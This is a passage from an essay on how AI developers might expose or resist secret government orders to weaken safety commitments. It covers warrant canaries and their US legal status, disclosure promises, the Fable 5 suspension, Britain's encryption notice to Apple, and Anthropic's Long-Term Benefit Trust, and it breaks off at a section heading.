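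Suppose a company states in a report every six months that it has received no secret orders. In March it receives one that it is forbidden to disclose, so it leaves the statement out of its next report. The company has told nobody about the order, but anyone who compares the two reports can guess. EFF advises companies to wait a few months after each reporting period before publishing, so that they have time to ask a court whether they must keep the statement in. EFF prefers going to court to simply defying the government.

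### Secret orders and the right to say "zero"

Most American experience with canaries concerns national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. These letters demand customer records, such as who holds an account and which addresses exchanged messages, but not the content of the messages. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) reports that the FBI issued more than 15,000 letters seeking information on Americans in 2012.

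The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described the secrecy rules in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). A senior FBI official can add a gag to a national security letter by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy. The company then may not tell "any person" that the FBI asked for the records, though it can ask a court to review the gag. Surveillance orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover the content of messages, and they generally impose similar secrecy.

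In 2015 Congress let companies under these gags publish rough totals. They can report every six months in bands of 1,000, 500 or 250, or once a year in bands of 100, but a company that chooses narrower bands must combine more kinds of order in each total. The lowest band always starts at zero, so a company that had received four FISA orders and no national security letters could report 0–499 letters but could not say that it had received none.

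This rule applies to companies that have already received a national security request. The government at first told Twitter that even a company with nothing to report could not say so. It later conceded that a company that received no requests in a six-month period may say so, because that fact could not be classified, according to Twitter's amended complaint (Twitter, 2016). Just Security found that the government had cited rsync.net's canary in a brief and portrayed it as lawful. But in the same brief, the government argued that once a company has received any national security request, it may not reveal which type, even by listing the types it has never received.

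A truthful canary therefore seems lawful in the United States for a company that has received nothing. The government's caveat could be a serious problem for a large AI developer. A company with hundreds of millions of users has probably received a routine letter about one of them, and after that it can never again truthfully publish a canary covering every national security request. It would have to publish a narrower one covering only orders to override its safety commitments.

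### Can a government force a company to keep a false canary?

Warrant canaries rely on the legal theory that a government may be able to order silence but cannot easily order a lie. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to censor it. New Hampshire, for example, could not make drivers display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their number plates. Just Security quotes a federal judge, Robert Sack, who thought Galileo's trial would probably be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, rather than making him deny it.

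Wexler turned this intuition into a legal argument. Outside commercial speech, when the government forces people to say something true for the sake of its message, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a measure narrowly tailored to it. Forcing someone to say something false should face a test at least as strict. Wexler thought the government would struggle to show narrow tailoring, since it already let some companies report in bands of 250 and could offer a canary's publisher the same option. She acknowledged the likely reply that switching from "none" to "0–249" would itself reveal the order.

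The government might not need to compel a lie, because it could treat the removal of a canary as a forbidden disclosure. A canary works only because readers take its removal as a message. A company that arranged this in advance, perhaps with a page explaining what the removal would mean, will have trouble persuading a judge that it merely stayed silent. The security expert Bruce Schneier had long dismissed canaries for this kind of reason. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, Schneier (2016) wrote that a gag order is serious and that "this sort of high-school trick won't fool judges for a minute", but added that canaries seemed to be working so far.

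Later rulings have also weakened Wexler's argument. She hoped that a forced canary would trigger strict scrutiny even if courts judged ordinary gags by an easier test. The Ninth Circuit has since applied strict scrutiny to the gags on national security letters and upheld them anyway. Wexler had foreseen that judges who upheld the gags under strict scrutiny would probably allow forced canaries too.

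The reasoning in Twitter's case is discouraging for canaries, although the case was not about them. In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the requests it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero for any kind of order it had not received. The FBI said the figures were classified, and Twitter sued that October. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in March 2023.

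Judge Daniel Bress, writing for the court, relied mainly on classified declarations that Twitter's lawyer could not read, although the lawyer had passed a background investigation. The FBI's public declaration warned that adversaries could learn "whether or when the recipient received a particular type of process at all". Readers learn this when a canary disappears. Bress also wrote that the government has more freedom to keep secret what people learn by taking part in a confidential government process than what they know for themselves. On that view, a company can say "we have received no order" while that is true, but the fact that an order has arrived is the government's information.

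In the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), which the Supreme Court declined to review, Twitter had asked for permission before publishing, so the courts never had to decide whether a company must keep a canary that has become false. When EFF helped launch a canary-monitoring site in 2015, it knew of no court that had addressed the question, and none appears to have done so since. A company might win, since judges dislike forcing people to lie. But as Just Security warned, the government would probably go to court only when it had a strong case for secrecy, against a company that could not see the evidence.

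The theory fails in some countries. Australian law forbids people to disclose whether certain kinds of warrant exist, so they can't say that they have received none or that they have received one. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns publishers that, for several kinds of warrant, the distinction between speaking and staying silent does not protect them there.

### Canaries that disappeared

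Apple published one of the best-known canaries in 2013: "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act." The US government used Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In September 2014 people noticed that the sentence was missing, and some concluded that Apple had received such an order. Wexler thought this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in how Apple laid out its reports.

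Pinterest's case is more persuasive. From July 2013 its quarterly reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 it changed this to "0–249" and began reporting national security requests every six months, which is the format the law sets for companies that have received them. EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, because it could otherwise have kept reporting zero. Congress started the bands at zero to hide a company's first order, but they cannot hide it when the company has previously published an exact zero.

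Reddit's canary was missing from the transparency report the company published in 2016. The news spread quickly, and web searches for warrant canaries rose about tenfold. Schneier stated as fact that Reddit had received a national security letter, although this was an inference. He then asked what anyone was supposed to do about it, and could think of nothing useful. A letter can concern one user or millions, and nobody outside Reddit could tell which, or whether Reddit was fighting it.

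A few weeks later EFF and its partners closed Canary Watch, the monitoring site they had launched the year before. The list had grown from eleven canaries to almost seventy, and the partners said the project had run its course. They had also found canaries very hard to interpret. Publishers updated them days or weeks late, changed the wording or moved them to new addresses. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged, and others disappeared along with their websites. Almost every canary had its own format, so software could not easily check them. A later project to standardise and automate canaries, NLnet's *Canarytail*, won a grant in 2021 but never went ahead as planned.

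Some companies make statements about what they have done as well as what requests they have received. Cloudflare's *What is a warrant canary?* describes canaries about whether a company has weakened its encryption at a government agency's request. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also publishes a list of things it says it has never done. The makers of the encryption program Espionage stated both that they had put no backdoors in their software and that they had received no requests to do so. Such statements are closer to what an AI developer would need, because they concern demands to change a product rather than to hand over records.

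### What readers can infer from a missing canary

Canary Watch's experience suggests that accidents matter a great deal. A simple calculation shows how much, using invented numbers. Suppose that in any reporting period there is a 2% chance that a company receives a secret order. If it does, it removes its canary 90% of the time. If it does not, there is still a 3% chance that the canary goes missing because somebody forgot to update it or redesigned the website. The probability that a missing canary means an order is then

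(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.38.

In 10,000 such periods, the company would receive an order in 200 and remove its canary in 180 of those. In the other 9,800, the canary would go missing by accident 294 times. Of the 474 missing canaries, 180 would be real warnings. A missing canary would therefore raise the probability of an order from 2% to 38%, but a reader who assumed an order every time would be wrong most of the time.

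The result depends more on how often the company lets the canary lapse by accident than on how reliably it removes the canary after an order. If the company always removed the canary after an order, the probability that a missing canary signals an order would rise only to 40%. If it instead cut accidental lapses from 3% to 0.3%, the probability would rise to 86%. Readers can get much the same benefit by waiting. If a company fixes nine out of ten accidental lapses within a week, and never restores a canary that it removed because of an order, the probability is also 86% for a canary that is still missing after a week.

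A canary that appears on time is reassuring only if the company is free to remove it. With the original numbers, seeing the canary lowers the estimated chance of an order from 2% to about 0.2%. If the government could force companies to keep false canaries half the time, so that 45% of orders led to removal, the estimate would fall only to about 1.1%.

### A canary for an AI developer

No AI developer appears to publish a canary about its safety commitments, and no detailed proposal for one has attracted attention, though an obscure example could easily exist. Developers do have policies on demands for users' data. For instance, OpenAI says it gives law enforcement the content of users' conversations only in response to a warrant or equivalent, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS 2026). This policy protects users' privacy but doesn't address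 whether a government can have a safeguard removed.

A canary for safety commitments might read like this:

> As of 1 December 2026, no government has ordered this company to release or keep in service a model above a capability threshold without the safeguards our policy requires, switch off or weaken those safeguards for any customer, retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or give anyone outside the company a copy of our model weights. We will publish the next statement on 1 January 2027.

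If a canary listed each kind of demand separately, readers could see which kind the developer had received. That would help them decide how worried to be, since handing over weights is much harder to reverse than relaxing a filter for one agency. But the FBI objected to this sort of detail in Twitter's report. A single sentence covering all four kinds of demand would be less informative but might be easier to defend in court.

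The word "ordered" also limits what the canary would reveal. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act but issued no order under it, so Anthropic could have truthfully published this statement throughout the dispute. Anthropic would have had to remove a broader statement, that no government had asked it to weaken a commitment, in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon began asking. Any company that sells to governments would probably have to remove the broader statement soon, because officials routinely ask suppliers for exceptions.

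A harder problem is that the person who signs the canary may not know about the order. Under US rules, people may see classified information only if they have clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know it. The government could deal with a few cleared engineers and tell no one else, and the person responsible for the canary would then go on signing a false statement in good faith. Such secrecy may become more common. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of very capable models, and the law firm Paul Weiss expects the government to classify the review's benchmarks.

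The company could require signatures from the people who would have to help carry out an order, such as whoever controls access to the weights. That makes the canary harder to bypass, but each extra signer is another person who might forget to sign. If three people must sign and each independently forgets 3% of the time, the canary lapses by accident in almost 9% of periods. With the other invented numbers unchanged, only about 17% of missing canaries would then be due to an order.

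Wexler suggested an alternative, "disclosure by design", that relies less on anyone's signature. A company builds its product so that outsiders can notice when a government has forced a change. For an AI model, an outside group could send the public version the same set of dangerous prompts every day and check that the safeguards still blocked them. If the model began answering, the group could ask why, even if the company had said nothing. The method would miss changes to a model that only a government can use, such as Claude Gov, and could not detect that someone had copied the weights.

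Wexler's most dramatic example is Lavabit, an email service whose founder, Ladar Levison, received secret orders for customer records. He shut the service down and posted a message hinting that the law prevented him from explaining why. Journalists soon guessed the reason. A court held Levison in contempt for delaying compliance with the orders. A large AI developer with investors and thousands of employees is unlikely to close its business and risk a legal penalty to warn the public.

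### Secret demands and open ones

A canary gives outsiders a reason to ask questions about a secret demand, which can be useful even when they learn no details. Techdirt's *Twitter Reveals Two National Security Letters After Gag Orders Lifted* recounts that a Senate staffer once told Cloudflare that the company could not have received a national security letter. It had received one, but the gag prevented its top lawyer from correcting him. If a canary about such letters had disappeared, the staffer would at least have had grounds for doubt, and legislators could have questioned the FBI in a closed hearing.

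The warning may come too late, though. A company that publishes monthly could hand over its weights the day after one statement, and readers would suspect nothing for weeks. EFF recommends a gap of several months to allow for litigation, and with that gap the government could have used the model for most of a year before anyone noticed. Publishing more often would shorten the delay but give the company less time to go to court before it had to remove the canary or lie.

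A canary may have more influence before a government makes any demand. Officials who badly want secrecy would have to consider that an order might become public, or that they would first have to fight over the canary in court. Some might drop a marginal request or take it to a developer without a canary. A determined government would accept the publicity. The company could still comply, and the canary would give it no legal ground to refuse.

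A warrant canary adds no information when a government demand is already public. When the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no way to admit only US citizens, so it disabled the model worldwide (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Customers could tell from the shutdown that something had happened, without a canary.

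## Promises to publish government orders

A disclosure trigger is a developer's promise to publish specified information when a specified event occurs, such as a government order to override a safeguard. A warrant canary can only warn people by disappearing, but a disclosure trigger would let them learn who had demanded what. The developer would still have to obey a valid gag order, so the promise works best when the government cannot keep its demand secret or has not tried to.

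### What the promise has to specify

A usable promise has five parts, and a company that leaves one of them vague can probably avoid publishing.

- The event. As with a canary, a promise limited to legal orders would miss threats like the Pentagon's, and one covering every official request would bury readers in routine correspondence. A workable version might cover any legal order about a safeguard or a release, plus any safeguard the company weakens because an official asked.
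- The content. The company can publish the order itself or only describe it. Either way it should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as instructions for getting around a filter.
- The deadline. If the company can reverse the change, publishing a few days afterwards may be soon enough. Nobody can undo a transfer of model weights, so a warning that comes after the transfer cannot prevent it.
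- The person who publishes. Somebody needs authority to publish without asking the chief executive first. Otherwise the company will decide case by case, whatever its policy says.
- The rule for gag orders. The company can promise to challenge the gag in court, to tell everyone the law still allows it to tell, and to publish once the gag ends. It cannot promise to publish regardless unless its staff are prepared to break the law.

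Without a promise to publish, a company can choose whether to disclose a government demand, and once it receives one it has reasons to stay quiet. Officials may offer better terms if it settles privately, and executives may not want to anger a regulator or a large customer. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed, but other companies may well have noticed the risk of public criticism.

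An earlier promise changes the bargaining much as the buyer's forfeit did in the car sale example. The company can truthfully tell officials that it has already committed to publishing, which makes it harder for them to bargain for its silence. Publishing under a standing rule may also look less hostile than a sudden press release. The promise makes silence more informative too. Readers learn little from a quiet month when a company publishes only when it likes, but if it has promised to publish, a quiet month means that no covered event has happened, unless a gag applies or the company has broken its word.

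Anthropic can drop the promise by amending its own policy, even on the day it complies with an order. A developer could make a disclosure promise harder to drop by writing it into customer contracts or by requiring several months' notice before any policy amendment takes effect.

### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, the government told Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United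 States, including the company's foreign employees.

The directive was an export control, but it restricted people already in the country. The lawyer Hengesbaugh, writing soon afterwards in *Thought for the week*, expected it to rest on the Commerce Department's "deemed export" rules, which restrict foreign nationals' access to controlled technology within the United States.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order's terms allowed American users to keep them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

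Anthropic announced the order the same day and said it would comply, but disputed the reasons for it. The company said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do.

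No disclosure trigger required this statement, so Anthropic chose whether to publish it and what to include. The statement described the government's letter without reproducing it, and Hengesbaugh, who had not seen the order, had to guess at its legal basis. A promise to publish the text, with any necessary deletions, would have let outside lawyers examine the government's authority.

The first account was also incomplete. On 30 June Anthropic added that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The omission may not have mattered much, because every other model Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also may not have had all the facts on the first evening. Still, the omission suggests that a disclosure trigger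 should require a fuller account some weeks after the first notice, since a company in a dispute will naturally begin with the facts that favour it.

#### How access returned

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Some accounts give the episode's length as 18 days, from the order to the end of the controls, and others as 19, from the order to Fable 5's return.

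Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department ended its licence requirement after Anthropic accepted various security commitments. Bove (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

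#### What publicity changed

Anthropic could hardly have hidden the shutdown of a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In its statement, Anthropic told users who was responsible and gave critics something to assess. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* records that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling". He thought it was inconsistent with the administration's willingness to loosen controls on sales of advanced chips to China. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

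This criticism may have made officials more eager to settle. But the government lifted the controls after it obtained a technical change and a list of commitments, so these concessions explain the outcome at least as well as the criticism does. Anthropic's disclosure did not delay the order, since the company removed access as soon as it could.

The order also differed from a forced deployment because it stopped Anthropic from supplying a model, and no safety commitment obliged the company to keep that model available. In its statement, Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it did so through a transparent statutory process.

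If the government had instead ordered Anthropic to switch off a classifier for one agency, ordinary users would not have noticed. Disclosure would have been much more valuable, and the government would have had more reason to forbid it. The Fable 5 case shows that a willing company can publish an order within hours when no gag applies. It is weak evidence about what would happen if the company preferred to settle quietly or the government wanted secrecy.

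### Requests that never become orders

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that set up a framework for voluntary federal oversight of advanced models. Just Security cites a critic, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who thought the order identified the right problems but should have made the framework binding.

Voluntary arrangements are hard to cover with a disclosure trigger. Suppose officials test a model before its release and ask the developer to relax a filter for a government laboratory. The developer agrees, perhaps because it wants a quick review next time. Nobody has issued an order, so a promise to publish orders does not apply. A request to hold a model back can also fall outside such a promise. DW reports that, around the time of the Fable 5 restrictions, OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6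 model to vetted partners.

If the framework stays unpublished, or if the government classifies its benchmarks, as Paul Weiss expects, outsiders cannot check whether such a request is based on a test result or on an official's dislike of a company. A developer that has seen classified results may also be unable to explain why it agreed to the request.

A developer could partly solve this problem by limiting its promise to its own conduct. For example, it could promise to announce any safeguard it weakens at a government's request, without publishing the test results behind the request. It might state only that a named filter no longer applies to certain government users and that it made the change at an agency's request. This could still reveal more than the law allows, but the developer would have a stronger claim to publish facts about its own product than to publish the government's classified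 reasoning.

### Apple's secret notice

Britain provides a better test of secrecy. Its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the technical means for the authorities to obtain data. Britain's dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data. The user's devices hold the encryption keys and Apple has no copy, so it cannot read the data even with a valid warrant.

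#### The leak and the withdrawal

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served Apple in January with a notice requiring a general ability to view encrypted material. According to *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the first public judgment in the case, the newspaper's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant advising the United States on encryption. Apple declined to comment. The law bars companies from revealing, even to the US Congress, whether they have received such a notice (FIPR, *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice*, 2025).

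Later in February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product and never would. It gave no reason for withdrawing the feature, and The Record notes that if the reason was a notice, the law would have prohibited Apple from saying so. People could connect the withdrawal with the notice only because someone else had already leaked the story.

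#### The first fight over secrecy

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about Britain's surveillance powers. The government wanted to hide the existence of the case and asked the tribunal not to announce that a hearing would take place.

Singh and Johnson, the two judges, thought this would be "a truly extraordinary step". The tribunal listed the hearing without naming the parties and held it in private, so that the government could argue for secrecy without revealing the information it wanted to protect. Ten media organisations, several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress sent in objections.

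On 7 April 2025 the judges allowed publication of what they called the bare details: Apple was suing the home secretary, and the case concerned her power to issue these notices. They did not say whether Apple had received one. The members of Congress had also asked for permission to discuss the alleged notice. The tribunal had no power to grant it and told them they could raise the matter with the home secretary.

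#### American pressure and a second notice

The US government had begun to object soon after the leak. On 25 February Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that she shared two legislators' "grave concern" about a backdoor into Americans' data. President Trump said the British demand was like something you hear about China.

In July the Financial Times quoted a British official as saying that the dispute was annoying the US vice-president and that the Home Office would have to back down. In August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the part of its demand that would have reached Americans' encrypted data.

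Her announcement did not settle what Britain had done. Later that month, Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported on a court filing that described worldwide access to iCloud users' data. According to the article, the filing used "assumed facts", which a court treats as true so that lawyers can argue about the law. The filing therefore could not prove what the notice contained or whether it was still in force.

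On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. This one covered only British users, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

#### The tribunal confirms the notice

For most of this period the government officially refused to confirm or deny any notice, and outsiders could not easily get round this. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator rejected a complaint from someone who had asked the Home Office about the notice. Its decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), upheld the department's refusal to say whether it held the information.

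The tribunal reached a different result on 19 November 2026. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that judges normally defer heavily to the home secretary on national security. In the April 2025 ruling, the tribunal had said it was bound to accept her conclusion unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. But the government's evidence was thin. The government said it had investigated the press reports and found no official source, but it gave no details. It had also produced no assessment showing that publication of the bare details in 2025 had done damage.

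*UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. A government that has confirmed an order to reporters has trouble arguing that a judge's confirmation would endanger the country. The judges also noted that anyone could find out about the order from Google's chatbot.

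The government had made another exception to its policy by letting Apple talk to selected American officials. *Apple Inc v Home Secretary*, the November judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), quotes a letter in which two US legislators wrote that Apple had told Congress that Britain allowed it to brief the attorney general, the vice-president and their staff, but forbade it to discuss the issue in further detail with Congress. The Home Office could therefore decide which foreign officials heard Apple's side, and it excluded the legislators who had complained most publicly.

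The ruling confirms that Apple has received a notice, but the contents remain secret. The judges accepted that publishing all the material would damage national security and left open how much they might release later. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027, and the tribunal can hear at least two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. Those two concern whether the power covers interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

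TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the UK government does not have to reverse its demand, and that Apple's Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain.

### Disclosure, withdrawal and foreign pressure

The leak contributed to Britain's apparent retreat in August 2025, although publicity alone may not explain it. Gabbard wrote that she had not known about the notice until the press reported it, so the disclosure probably started the American campaign. Apple might eventually have obtained permission to tell US officials, but the British government, its opponent in the dispute, would have decided when Apple could speak and to whom.

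Publicity had much less effect without pressure from a powerful foreign government. Newspapers around the world covered the story in February, but there is no sign that Britain narrowed its demand until the White House had objected for months. The British officials who spoke to the Financial Times also attributed the expected retreat to American anger. Apple's pending lawsuit may also have contributed, since a government might rather replace a vulnerable order than defend it in court.

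American pressure also had limits. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, the first demand reportedly covered Americans' data as well as Britons', which appeared to conflict with data-sharing rules between the two countries. After Britain issued the September order, two senior British figures told the Financial Times that the United States had stopped pressing Britain to withdraw it. If the new order covers only British users, as reported, the US government had got what it wanted for Americans and had little reason to defend anyone else. A foreign government that supports a company protects its own interests, which may overlap with the company's promise for only part of a dispute.

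Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to the affected data and can supply it in response to a valid legal request. The Record therefore concludes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied" for British users. Apple kept its literal promise never to build a backdoor, but withdrawing the feature removed the protection for users who would have turned it on. The withdrawal did not satisfy the reported demand for access to accounts in other countries, where Apple continued to offer the feature.

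If success means only that the government didn't get what it demanded, Apple's resistance probably succeeded for users abroad and failed for many in Britain. The failure was partial, because iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted there.

#### Withdrawing a model

An AI developer could also respond to an order by withdrawing a product. Apple removed a protection and kept the service running, but an AI developer that did the same with its safeguards would break its safety commitment. To keep the commitment, it would have to shut down the model or refuse to supply it to the government concerned.

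The Fable 5 episode shows that a developer can cut off a public model worldwide very quickly. Doing so voluntarily would be extremely expensive and would harm users uninvolved in the dispute. It would still deny the government an unrestricted version of the service, as long as the government had no copy of the weights and could not force the company to resume supply. The Defense Production Act might let a US president force it to do so.

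The option is weakest in military systems. Anthropic cannot shut down a Claude model once it is running inside the Pentagon, and the US government now wants similar limits on all its suppliers. Three days after the June executive order, the administration issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Just Security quotes a provision that directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that national security staff depend on for their missions.

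A week later the same government made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using its models. A developer therefore needs to negotiate any right of withdrawal before it supplies a model, because once an agency depends on the model, the government will treat a threat to withdraw it as a security problem.

### Who has promised to publish, and who else could

Anthropic publicised both the Pentagon's ultimatum and the Fable 5 directive, but it does not appear to have bound itself to publicise future orders. Its scaling policy contains no such promise, although its regular Risk Reports might reveal an override some months later. The commitments it made when Fable 5 returned are mostly about what it will tell the government, such as sharing threat intelligence reports with officials before publishing them. None of these commitments requires it to tell the public what officials ask of it.

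Other developers may have promised more. Anthropic has a good record of speaking up, but it wanted to contest both demands, so publication served its interests. A disclosure trigger would be most useful when the same company wanted a contract, a licence or a quick settlement more than a public argument.

Relying on employees to publish an order when the company cannot is risky. An employee who learns of the order at work may face the same ban on disclosure as the company, or one attached to a security clearance. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to officials or regulators, which is different from a right to publish an order. A company that asked an employee to leak on its behalf would probably be accused of breaching the ban too.

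An outside organisation has more freedom to publish a secret order if it learns of the order independently. Judging by its published sourcing, The Washington Post got its story from people other than Apple, and newspapers elsewhere repeated it. The sources may still have broken the law, and a newspaper might not be safe in every country. Leaks are also of little use to a developer designing a precommitment device, because it cannot count on one happening. If the developer arranges to tell an outside group about any secret order so that the group can publish it, telling the group is itself the forbidden disclosure.

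Courts offer a more dependable way to inform the public. Apple could not discuss its notice, but it could sue, and the tribunal then decided for itself what to make public. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own case and argued against secrecy in the open part of the proceedings. In August 2026 the tribunal notified the two groups of Apple's second complaint, and Liberty (2026) announced it, so the public learned of the challenge lawfully without Apple commenting on the notice.

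A developer could include in its disclosure trigger a promise to challenge any gag on an order to weaken a safeguard, and to ask the court to publish at least the existence of the case. The court might refuse. Britain's tribunal confirmed the notice only after extensive leaks, and the government's own press briefings were some of the most damaging evidence against secrecy. If officials had kept quiet, the judges might well have deferred to them. Even with the leaks and briefings, official confirmation came about 22 months after the reported date of the first notice, which would be far too late to stop a transfer of model weights.

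## Independent trustees

Managers who answer to investors may prefer to quietly obey a government order rather than publish it or challenge it in court. Some developers have given part of the power to make this decision to a trustee body, a group of people without a financial stake in the company who control its board or some of its decisions. Anthropic has one and OpenAI has something similar, both mainly to limit commercial pressure.

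### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee has a financial stake in Anthropic.

The Trust had four members by late October 2026, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was still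 a trustee when Bernanke joined, but UA.News' October list omits him.

The Trust's power comes from a special class of Anthropic stock. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers, explains that Anthropic first became a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company can weigh a stated mission, and the interests of people the company affects, alongside profit. Anthropic then created the Class T stock, which gave the trustees the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

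In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for a planned public share sale. The prospectus sets out five classes of share, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
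| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, enough to choose who fills the board seats that the Trust does not control.

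The trustees do not run the company or approve its models. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. To remove him, they would have to install directors willing to do it. Anthropic also gives the Trust notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The trustees can then object before the company acts, but the company does not need their consent.

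### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics have doubted that the Trust could resist even investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the detailed terms. Trustees who blocked something lucrative might soon lose their powers.

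Anthropic defends the arrangement as an experiment whose mistakes it might need to correct. Most changes to the Trust require the trustees' agreement. Stockholders can act without it only by a large supermajority, which rises as the Trust gains control of more board seats. This protects the Trust reasonably well in ordinary disagreements with investors, but less well if a few large investors hold most of the votes or if everyone with a financial stake wants the same thing.

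The same essay warned that formal power in an AI company may differ from real power, and gave OpenAI as the example. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as it had the legal right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they tried to impose a decision that the employees opposed.

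The new share structure gives outside investors less say and the founders more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Once enough founders have left, the Class F share will expire and the Trust will have the most power. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, which seems a fair description of its present members.

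The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will simply have to trust the founders to do the right thing. Anthropic declined to comment, citing rules restricting what companies can say before a share offering. Concentrating votes in the founders' hands helps a company resist a government because frightened investors cannot easily force a settlement, but a government that wins over four founders also wins the general vote.

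### When an order arrives

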